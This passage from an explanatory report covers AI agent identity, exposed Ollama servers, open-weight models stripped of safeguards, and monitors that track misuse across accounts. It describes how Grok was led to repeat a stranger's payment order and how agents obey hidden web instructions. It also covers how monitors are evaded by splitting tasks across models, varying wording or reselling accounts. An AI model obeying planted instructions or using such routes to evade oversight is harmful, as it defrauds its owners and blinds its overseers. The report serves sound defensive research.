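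Simple limits at the end of the chain avoid this question. Bankr already offered a read-only mode, lists of approved recipients and a switch that stops Bankrbot from acting on replies. A list of approved recipients would have blocked the payment to the stranger however the order arrived. Grok's wallet had no such list, perhaps because Bankr had created the wallet automatically and nobody at xAI, Grok's developer, was managing it.

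### Names, signatures and responsible owners

If Bankrbot or a shop's website could identify who sent a request, it could apply different rules to different senders. The oldest method relies on senders to identify themselves. Programs that fetch web pages normally include a short label, and a well-behaved bot's label names its operator, but a bot can also use the label of an ordinary browser. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising a crawler, and Amazon has taken a similar complaint about Perplexity's shopping agent to court.

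Moltbook tried to check that its users were AIs by setting a puzzle that only an AI was supposed to solve quickly, but a person could give the puzzle to a chatbot and post its answer. In the week after the puzzle appeared, the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Moltbook also loosened its rules on following at the same time, which may have contributed to the rise.

Cryptographic signatures are much harder to fake. The bot's operator creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other on its own website. The bot uses the secret key to sign parts of each request, including the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time. The site looks up the public key and uses it to check the signature. An impostor who copies the operator's name still can't produce a valid signature without the secret key, and can't reuse an old one after it expires.

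This method, called Web Bot Auth, builds on an internet standard from 2024. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025, and Amazon added signing to a browser service for agents later that year. Cloudflare checks signatures for the websites it serves. The method suits large companies, which want websites to let their agents in. Someone who runs OpenClaw on a laptop has less reason to set it up, and a scammer has no reason to. A website that turned away every unsigned request would also lose many harmless visitors, so for now a signature mostly helps an agent get better treatment.

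A signature of this kind identifies the company that runs the agent, and that company may have millions of users. A third approach gives each agent an identifier tied to a person who is responsible for it. Moltbook has a simple version, in which an owner claims an agent by email and a post on X. In June 2026 the site listed 206,839 of its 2,895,874 registered agents, or about 7%, as verified by a human.

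An identifier no longer reliably shows who is behind a post once the secret key that protects it leaks. The database that Wiz found contained the secret keys of every agent on Moltbook, so until the site fixed the flaw, anyone could have posted as any of them. A victim who traced an impostor's harmful post would have found the agent's registered owner instead of the person responsible.

Identifiers also reduce privacy. The same database listed the email addresses of about 17,000 owners next to their names on X. Even without a leak, a permanent identifier would let websites link a user's visits. Someone who uses an agent to look up a clinic, a lawyer and a job advert could be recognised at each, although they might have visited all three anonymously with a browser. A company that issues identifiers, and so decides which agents count as legitimate, could also shut out small developers and people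 who run their own agents.

Cryptography can ease part of the conflict. An issuer can confirm that a real person is behind an agent without telling the website who that person is, and the agent can use a different pseudonym on each site. A shop could then permanently ban an abusive visitor, but could not find out which other sites that visitor had used. But a victim can't identify the agent's owner unless the issuer keeps a record and is willing or legally obliged to disclose it.

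Knowing the sender is most useful against repeated abuse. Zerhoudi and colleagues used software to classify about 2.5 million posts and comments, and found that ten accounts had written 20.5% of those it labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious. Moltbook could have removed a fifth of this material by closing those ten accounts, provided their owners did not open new ones. An identifier tied to a person would make it harder for them to do so.

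Bankrbot had correctly identified the account that posted the order, so a signature would have done little to protect Grok's wallet. Grok had repeated the words of a stranger who wanted the money. Similarly, an agent that obeys a hidden instruction on a web page would send a properly signed request, with its owner's identifier attached, for something the owner never wanted.

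## Models that run outside their developer's reach

Signatures and identifiers help only when whoever runs an agent wants websites to recognise it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on a laptop or a rented server without telling anyone, and the developer has no connection to that copy.

### What the developer gives up

The developer cannot monitor, restrict, withdraw or update a downloaded copy. If researchers found a weakness in a model the boot shop had downloaded, the developer could publish a corrected version, but the shop's copy would stay the same until someone at the shop replaced it.

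*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes these losses as permanent, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a released model, share the model and run it on a private system.

A business can use an open-weight model through a provider that hosts it, and the provider can still keep logs, filter replies and close accounts, as it would with any other model. When the model runs on the owner's machine, only the owner can do these things, and many owners have left their machines open to strangers.

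### Servers left open to the internet

Ollama is a free program that runs open-weight models on a person's own machine. By default it accepts requests only from that machine. The owner can change one setting to reach it from elsewhere, but it then accepts requests from the whole internet without requiring a password.

*Silent Brothers* describes a search for these open servers by SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, working with Censys. Over 293 days they recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. The host total includes every host they could reach, even briefly, and may include the same computer more than once because home internet addresses sometimes change.

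About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, accounted for nearly 76% of all observations, with each appearing more than 100 times. Another 36% appeared only once. The persistent hosts matter most to someone looking for a free model, because they will probably still be available the next day.

Large cloud companies ran 32% of the hosts, and another 32% were on telecom and home networks. SentinelLABS could not assign 16 to 19% of hosts to any kind of network, depending on the classification method. Finding the person responsible is harder than that figure suggests, since knowing that a server is in a German data centre does not reveal who rents it. The blog post *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026) points out that an outsider can't tell a student's side project from a system that processes customers' data for a regulated company.

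Just over 48% of the hosts advertised that they could use tools, which SentinelLABS considers the most serious risk. The advertisement shows only that a model on the host can write a tool request. The owner may not have connected any tools to carry it out, so the share of hosts on which a stranger could read files or run programs is probably well below 48%.

Few owners seem to have set up their servers for misuse. At least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, had a standard system prompt meant to switch off the model's refusals. The true number is higher, because the researchers could read only the prompts that servers revealed. Most of the other owners were probably hobbyists and businesses that changed the setting for convenience.

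### Why the counts differ

Other researchers have published very different totals. Cisco, the network equipment company, used Shodan's existing index of connected machines. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports the company's own scan on a single day. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports a later search of Shodan.

| Source | When | How it found servers | Servers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | September 2025 | Shodan's index, on Ollama's usual port | 1,139, of which 214 were serving models |
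| Censys | September 2025 | A one-day view of all ports | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | April 2026 | Shodan's index | Over 25,000 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Repeated scans | 175,108, of which about 23,000 were persistent |

A port is a numbered channel through which a machine accepts connections. Cisco checked only Ollama's usual port, but Censys found more than a quarter of the servers on other ports. That explains only a small part of the difference between Cisco's count of 1,139 and Censys's count of 21,100 in the same month. Most of the difference probably arose because Shodan did not yet recognise many Ollama servers.

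This also casts doubt on how much the number has grown. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* compares the 25,000 with Cisco's count and argues that better indexing cannot explain a 22-fold increase. But if about 21,100 servers were already visible in September 2025, the number could have grown by less than a fifth by April 2026.

Some of the servers are decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. Censys became suspicious because over half of the hosts it found were on one Amazon network, where most machines ran an implausibly large number of services. It removed all hosts with more than 45 services, which halved its count. SentinelLABS does not mention a similar correction, and decoys also stay online for long periods, so some of its persistent hosts may be decoys.

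Censys then sent two harmless questions to the models on the remaining 10,600 hosts, and about 1,500 hosts answered at least one. Some of the others may have been too slow to reply in time. A stranger could therefore have used at least that many servers that day, far fewer than 175,108 but enough to be useful to a spammer.

### Other people's prompts on the owner's bill

Anyone who finds an open server can send it prompts, and the owner pays for the electricity or the rented machine. SentinelLABS warns that open servers suit spam, phishing and other work that needs a large volume of text. Hosted providers limit how fast customers can send requests and employ staff to detect abuse, but an open server may have no such limits and nobody reading its logs. A stranger on an open server can also write a new system prompt, instead of having to get around the existing one as freeloaders on a shop's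 chatbot do.

Strangers can also change the server. Ollama's documented functions include deleting a model, installing another and creating one with a different system prompt. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports a test on its author's own machine in which Ollama deleted a model without requiring a password. If a small firm's staff relied on such a server, a stranger could replace the firm's instructions, and the staff might notice only odd answers.

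Open servers on home networks could also make bots harder to identify. Websites tend to trust home internet addresses because they usually belong to people. SentinelLABS says attackers could route malicious traffic through a home server to make it appear to come from an ordinary household, though the model would need a working connection to outside tools.

The scans counted servers that strangers could use but did not measure how many strangers used them, and Censys cites only individual cases of misuse. Establishing the scale would require logs from the servers, and an owner who doesn't know that a server is open is unlikely to be reading them.

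### Copies without safeguards

Some people remove a model's trained refusals and publish the result. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) follows these models from Hugging Face to the applications that use them. Between January 2024 and March 2026, the researchers found 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 repackaged copies, an average of 2.4 copies per original. Most of the copies are compressed to fit on cheaper machines.

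The average number of copies per original differed greatly between producers. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine each. The remaining originals averaged fewer than two copies each, and some may have had none.

Copies of a model still work after the original is deleted, because each copy is a complete model that runs without the original. The copies are usually in someone else's account, in a different format, or on a different website. To remove a model, a site has to find every copy it hosts, including those whose names don't mention the original, and it cannot delete copies on other sites or private machines. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that 33% of the models without safeguards they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms.

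Hugging Face no longer shows the account of one of the three largest redistributors, which had published 936 copies. 10a Labs says these models persist as further copies elsewhere but does not say how many of the 936 can still be downloaded, so the account's closure may have reduced their availability.

New stripped models are also appearing faster. Producers published about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when a new tool automated most of the work. Since then they have published about 338 a month. The tool lets people with little skill strip a model, which few people could do before. Some of the demand is commercial. One company commissioned a stripped model and sells access to it, and other people have made 73 repackaged copies of that model.

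10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use, recommend or default to a stripped model. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the rest as ambiguous.

The 25% figure calls for some caution. An AI classifier sorted the applications, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgments. The definition of malicious is broad, and only nine of the applications were dedicated to generating malware. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. There was no category for harmless applications, so a tool that a lawyer uses to summarise violent evidence because ordinary models refuse to do so would count as ambiguous.

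The applications also averaged only about seven "stars", which users give to show interest, so many may have no users beyond their author. However, the researchers searched only Hugging Face and public code on GitHub, and criminals have good reason to keep their tools private.

There is better evidence that the models themselves lack safeguards. Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 such models by a different method, then tested a random sample of 84 and found that none had effective safeguards. Their total includes models that never had safeguards, so it can't show how many models had their safeguards removed.

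### Many machines, few suppliers

Open-weight models run on machines all over the world, but most of the models come from a few developers. In SentinelLABS's scan, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2 held the top three places by number of observations, hosts and days online. Nearly half of the hosts had models in the same compressed format. The researchers call this a "governance inversion" because thousands of owners are responsible for running the models but depend on a few developers' decisions.

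The method may partly explain the concentration. The researchers looked only for Ollama, whose users naturally choose from its own library of ready-to-run models. But 10a Labs found a similar pattern among stripped models. Llama, Gemma and Mistral's models made up 84% of those with an identified Western parent, and Qwen made up 80% of those with a Chinese parent.

Developers have the most power before release, when they decide what a model learns and whether to publish it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI measured its new model's ability to write working attack code and reduced that ability before publishing the weights. Anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals with a little retraining, but restoring an ability the model lacks should take more work.

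Moonshot's effort seems to have had a limited effect. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model did about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June on three simulated company networks, and that it refused none of the institute's hacking tasks. Attacking a network takes many skills, including writing attack code, finding passwords and moving between machines, and Moonshot may have weakened only one of them.

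10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers of stripped models, and 61% of them had published only one, so acting against producers one by one would be slow. However, just three redistributors made 52% of the repackaged copies. If all three stopped, many new models would take longer to reach people who cannot compress a model themselves. Other redistributors would probably take over, because the work is largely automatic and the originals would still be public.

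The sites that make models easy to install may matter more. New applications using stripped models began to increase in mid-2025, before the jump in production, and 10a Labs links the rise to a popular library that lets users install a model with very little effort. That library appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications, compared with 14% for direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of stripped models, available there by default, powers 30% of the applications. Removing the family from the library would inconvenience casual users, though anyone with moderate skill could find it elsewhere.

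The simplest way to protect servers that are open by accident is to change the serving software. If Ollama required a password whenever an owner opened it to the internet, new servers would be safer without anyone having to contact their owners. Existing servers would stay open until their owners updated them. Hosting companies can also warn customers or disconnect a server, but only the internet provider might have that authority over a machine in someone's home.

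Governments could pressure a small number of developers, but no single government could pressure them all. By 10a Labs' count, 57% of stripped models descend from Western models and 38% from Chinese ones. If one country restricted its developers, people could switch to another country's models, as they already do when a better one appears.

Concentration also creates a shared weakness. If someone found a way to make a popular model misbehave, it would probably work on thousands of servers at once, and the developer could not fix any of them remotely.

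### How far open models trail closed ones

How much the loss of control matters depends partly on what the downloaded models can do. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open and closed models using a general index of AI ability. An open model's lag on a given day is the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high.

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

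Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag then grew by a day every day, and it will fall when someone releases a better open model. It can't be used to predict when open models will catch up with the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the earlier scores in private, so the lag behind the best models in existence may be longer.

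Open models are further behind on cybersecurity than on general abilities. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The leading open model at the time was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In May, Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months across general abilities. AISI estimated the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025, and its December tests of Kimi suggest that the gap has stayed about the same since.

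The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and the result suggests that this raises open models' scores more than closed models'.

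These estimates are for the largest open models, which few people can run at home. Kimi K3, the base for K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier, and takes up about 1,400 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter. The most common size on the open servers in SentinelLABS's scan was 8 to 14 billion parameters, which needs only about 4 to 7 gigabytes at the same precision. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best closed models within a year or less. Someone with a good home computer is therefore further behind the best closed models than someone who can rent a server for the largest open ones, but probably not by many years.

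### The case for publishing weights

An open-weight model gives its user more privacy, because nobody else has to receive the prompts. A clinic could summarise patients' notes on a machine in its own building, but it would still have to secure that machine. The thousands of servers left open show how easily people fail to do so.

Users who run a model themselves also depend less on one supplier. AISI points out that the provider cannot alter or retire their copy. Kaya and colleagues found two website chatbots that had broken after the provider withdrew their model, and a downloaded copy would have prevented this.

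Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of work that companies might never have done. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa use a small model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants without an internet connection. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has long campaigned for open technology and is not neutral, but these examples don't depend on its opinion of the wider debate.

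Open models also put pressure on prices. AISI estimates that a long test on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Not all of the cheaper models got as far. According to Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, many people still pay for the best closed model, but the price of a task drops sharply once an open model can do it.

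Researchers need a model's weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's own. With the weights, outsiders can study how a model works, but they may not know everything it was trained on. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the accepted definition of open-source AI requires.

### The case for restraint

The main argument against publishing some models is that developers cannot undo a mistake. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks without human help. It also reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits if people distrust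 open ones.

However, organisations without that interest have found similar weaknesses in other open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, gave it. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, adds that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro in AISI's tests cost about $42, so price would not deter many criminals.

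Researchers at Epoch AI also used one such model, GLM-5.3, to study security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. Across six Firefox releases, the model turned these fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thinks people have exaggerated the cyber risks of open models. He had written that the world would have been more or less fine even if someone had released Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model with strong hacking abilities, as an open model in April 2026. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month without causing a disaster. That was before a wave of serious software flaws that people called "Black October". Lambert now says he largely stands by his view but is nervous about it, and that "fine" may be the wrong word for a period of costly repairs.

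GLM-5.3's quiet first month does not settle the question, because criminals may take longer than that to build a new model into their work. Black October does not settle it either, because disclosures of flaws do not show that open models found them, or that attackers exploited them before the fixes arrived. Lambert also points out that an attacker with a working attack on Firefox still has to get people to visit a harmful website.

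Defenders can use the same models, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. This matters most to people who are not given access to closed models. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, while a volunteer who maintains a small program can download GLM-5.3 and use it to look for flaws. But the maintainer has to fix every flaw and persuade users to update, while an attacker needs only one flaw that still works.

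Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models leaves little point in restricting closed ones. If an open model can do the same things a few months later, the restriction has only delayed the problem. AISI considers that delay valuable because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The delay is more useful to a large bank that installs fixes within days than to a hospital that takes a year.

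Much of the disagreement is about how much a new release adds to what people can already download. A new 8-billion-parameter model that writes slightly better emails adds little, and the benefits to privacy and competition easily justify it. The case for restraint is much stronger for the first open model with a dangerous new ability. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would not have affected Kimi or GLM, which come from China.

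A developer can also delay publishing a model's weights instead of withholding them entirely. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and offered it through its own apps and API for 11 days before it published the weights. A delay of a few months would give a developer a better chance to see how people misuse a model while it can still make changes, but competitors might publish first.

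## What a single provider cannot see

Even a developer that keeps its model's weights private can monitor only the requests that reach its own service, and it can identify senders only by their accounts. One person may hold several accounts, buy access through a reseller, or split a job among different companies' models.

### One operation, several models

In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the campaign seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports mentioned open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, that the operators ran themselves.

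The refusal worked but did not stop the campaign, and OpenAI knows this only because the user came back. The campaign seems to have had little effect. Most of the posts OpenAI found got no response, and the campaign's most popular meme on one art-sharing site had 108 views.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes another operation that OpenAI could see only partly in its own logs. OpenAI banned a group of accounts, probably in China, that generated posts criticising American tariffs and technology policy. The X accounts that published these posts were linked to other accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. None of the posts from those other accounts appeared to come from OpenAI's models, so its investigators had to find the connection on X.

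AI companies sometimes discover that they have been watching the same people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company was increasingly catching groups that seemed to use several models, but gave no count. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that one of these groups also appeared in an Anthropic threat report.

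Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) argued in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that developers cannot establish a model's risks by testing it in isolation. A capable model may refuse harmful requests, while a weaker one accepts them but does the work badly. Someone who uses both may accomplish a harmful task that neither would have completed alone, even if the capable model gives only harmless answers.

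Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together completed about 43% of 300 programming tasks with a harmful aim, while neither completed more than about 3% alone. The gain was smaller for Mixtral 8x7B, another open-weight model, which improved only from 25% to 31% when paired with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 judged the results, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a few wrong judgments could not explain a rise from 3% to 43%.

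All these models are now obsolete, but the argument does not depend on them. Making the capable model better at refusing harmful requests would not help, because it receives only harmless ones. Combining models is useful only while the capable one can do something the other cannot, so as open-weight models catch up on a task, people will have less reason to use a closed one.

### Memory across conversations

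A typical monitor is a second model that reads one conversation and classifies it as harmful or not. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) showed how much such a monitor can miss. The paper defines misuse uplift on a set of harmful tasks T as Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T), where r_attack(T) is the share of tasks that someone completes with a strong model's help and r_weak(T) is the share that a weak model without safeguards completes alone.

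Measuring uplift requires tasks that the weak model cannot do and the strong one refuses. Brown and colleagues generated thousands of biology questions and kept the 50 that met both conditions. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly, because it refused nearly all. A weak model that could ask GPT-5 harmless-looking questions answered 50.6% correctly. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

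The researchers then tested whether a detector could recognise harmless-looking questions that served a harmful purpose. They measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen harmful question as more suspicious than a harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. Llama Guard, a detector from Meta, scored 60%. Training it on examples of this kind of misuse raised the score to 76%.

A detector can do better if it has access to the user's earlier prompts. For each user, Brown and colleagues saved the 30 most suspicious of up to 400 prompts and had a model judge them together. With a larger model as judge, the score rose from 71% to 86%, but the trained Llama Guard improved only from 76% to 79%. Saving the most recent prompts worked less well, because a run of harmless questions could push the suspicious ones out of memory. Many harmless questions also caused more false alarms in the version that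 saved the most suspicious prompts.

This kind of memory works only if the provider can link a user's conversations to one account. Brown and colleagues point out that changing accounts takes time and money, and may itself look suspicious.

### Monitoring across accounts

The next step is to look for patterns across all the accounts on a service. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this while people are using the service.

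An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Software then converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the centres of existing groups of similar conversations. The software picks the group with the largest ⟨eₜ, cⱼ⟩, which measures the similarity between the new embedding eₜ and the centre cⱼ of group j. If that value is too low, it starts a new group.

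The system compares each request with a limited number of group centres, which takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. Most requests go no further, so about 99% had almost no extra delay. If a request looks suspicious, or its group has collected enough suspicious conversations from different sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request.

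The researchers hid simulated attacks among ordinary conversations with AI agents. In the table, an attack counts as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1 to 87.2% | 2.35 to 3.09% |
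| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time, more sensitive | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The new monitor also caught attacks sooner. On a measure of the slowest cases, the number of harmful steps before detection fell from about 37 to 25, so an attacker could still do a lot before being caught.

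Six testers who fully understood how the monitor worked then attacked it for two months. They found that varying the wording could scatter related requests across several groups, so the researchers changed the design. The monitor also caught many ordinary attempts to get past a model's refusals, because the testers reused similar wording under new accounts.

The tests have two main weaknesses. They counted puzzles from hacking competitions as harmful, though many people solve them to learn about security. The judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so a newer model might do better. The advantage of monitoring across accounts shrank as the share of harmless conversations grew, and on a real service that share would be far larger.

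The biggest obstacle to this kind of monitoring is that one operator has to hold the conversations from every account. In the tests, an open-weight model coordinated each attack where the monitor could not see it, but a single provider handled all the other work. If that work were spread over three companies, each would have only about a third of the evidence, and possibly none would have enough to raise an alarm.

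Even conversations with one company's model may not all be in one place. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes networks of fraudulent accounts that used Claude through the company's own API and through other firms' cloud services.

### Rare misuse and false alarms

Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It raises 95 true alarms, but 0.1% of 9,999,900 harmless sessions is about 10,000, so the share of alarms that are true is

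95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%.

Although the detector classifies 99.9% of sessions correctly, more than 99 of every 100 sessions it flags are harmless. At five minutes each, one person would need about 840 hours, or 21 weeks of full-time work, to check every flagged session. For even half of the flagged sessions to be harmful, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in 105,000.

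Published tests allow far more false alarms than that. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, note that misuse is rare in real use but common in the tests designed to study it. Their own test let monitors flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, which would be a million of the 10 million sessions. At the 1.47% rate in the table, a monitor would refuse something in about 147,000 harmless sessions.

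A second check can remove most false alarms. If it kept 90% of the true alarms and rejected 99% of the false ones, about 86 true and 100 false alarms would remain. But this result depends on the two checks making different mistakes, and both checks may flag a security engineer's legitimate work as an attack.

Grouping similar sessions also lets reviewers check the largest groups first. If the 95 true alarms come from five operations, each accounts for an average of 19 related sessions, while many of the false alarms are unrelated to one another. Some large groups will still be innocent, such as a class of students doing the same security exercise.

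An alarm also has to come at the right time, because an early one interrupts work that may be innocent and a late one can't undo harm such as data theft. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as useful only if it came after an agent first committed to something harmful and before it completed the harmful goal. The best of the 17 monitor versions they tested were good at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones, but all 17 timed their alarms poorly when the user had split the task into parts.

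### Accounts for resale

A reseller has accounts with a provider and sells access to them. The buyer sends requests to the reseller's server, which forwards them to the provider as its own and returns the answers. The provider sees the reseller's account and internet address but not the buyer's.

Qian (2026) describes a large market of this kind in China, where Anthropic does not sell its models. Buyers include students, professors and programmers, and some pay about a tenth of the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they collect free trial credits, share one subscription among many customers, or use accounts bought with stolen cards. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, adds that some resellers send requests through unprotected customer support chatbots. A reseller's customer could therefore be using the boot shop's chatbot without knowing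 it, and the provider would see only the shop's account.

Resellers vary widely in size. In *Free tokens for sale*, Okta, which sells sign-up and login systems, describes one that accidentally revealed it had 881 users. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests made for this purpose with those of unrelated customers.

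That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so few of the accounts would have stood out by volume alone. Anthropic identified the operations from signs that many accounts shared, including payment methods, timing and thousands of nearly identical prompts. It competes with the three companies and has an interest in accusing them, though it says other firms had seen the same activity on their platforms.

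Qian thinks Anthropic misread the market by treating resellers as a tool designed for a few AI companies. The two views are compatible, because those companies could have bought access from the same resellers as everyone else. But if Qian is right, banning a reseller's accounts mostly affects ordinary customers, and the reseller can get new accounts within hours.

Buyers also give up privacy, because the reseller can store every prompt and answer. For a programmer, these may include an employer's confidential code. Qian reports that Chinese developers claim the resellers' real profit comes from selling these records, but nobody has verified how common this is.

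### Whether buyers get the model they paid for

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited some of these unofficial resellers. They searched the published code of papers from two 2024 conferences for requests sent to unofficial addresses, then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses. They found 17 resellers, whose services appeared in 187 papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the resellers, and four of the 17 have since closed.

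The researchers tested three of the resellers, each selling access to the same eight models, for a total of 24 combinations. They sent each combination a set of questions chosen to reveal differences between models, then compared the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the model the reseller had advertised. In a trial where the researchers knew which model was answering, the method wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time.

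The 45.83% does not show what share of buyers were cheated with a cheaper model. In four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same developer, which a dishonest reseller would have little reason to supply. Three more matched an older or less capable version from the same developer, and the other four matched a small open-weight model from a different developer.

Some of those last four are also doubtful. Two services sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics test. A model that small is very unlikely to do so well, so either the match was wrong or the resellers sent some requests to GPT-5 and others to a cheaper model.

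Passing the identity test did not guarantee quality either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed, but they scored about 37% on medical questions, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers had reduced the model's reasoning to save money. The three scores were nearly identical, so another possible explanation is that the resellers shared a supplier. Price had no clear relation to the loss of accuracy.

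These results come from three resellers in late 2025. Qian describes the study as an audit of 17 resellers, but the researchers did not test the models of the other 14. The audit still shows that a buyer cannot rely on a model's name or assume that its developer's safeguards come with it. Safety researchers who use resellers have the same problem. In one test, the real Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmful answers and the resellers' versions scored about 0.67, so a researcher using a reseller would have thought the model safer than it was.

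### Identity checks

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government identity document and a live selfie. Such checks make accounts more expensive to replace, but Qian describes software that produces convincing fake documents, and agents who recruit people in poorer countries to pass the checks in person. Iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for less than $30 each on the black market for Worldcoin, a project that uses the scans to identify people. If a verified account cost the same, 20,000 would cost less than $600,000, which an AI company could afford but most small fraudsters could not.

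A small reseller might need only a few verified accounts, because each can serve many customers. Verification also identifies the person who opened the account, who may be a stranger paid for ten minutes' work. That person could later have trouble with a bank or the police if someone reuses their face and documents for fraud.

Identity checks also burden honest users, who have to trust the provider, or the firm it hires, with documents that would be valuable to a thief. Some may stop asking about an illness or an abusive employer if their legal name is attached to the account. Limiting checks to suspicious accounts or to the most dangerous abilities would spare most people, but the false alarms in the earlier example show that many of the people checked would still be innocent.

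Okta recommends requiring passkeys, which are login credentials tied to a physical device, because bots cannot easily create them in bulk. Passkeys reveal much less about the user than a passport does. Okta has not seen them in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. But Okta sells the technology, and fraudsters have little reason to adapt until more providers require passkeys. Like the identifiers proposed for agents, a passkey cannot show on whose behalf a request was made.

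### Sharing warnings between companies

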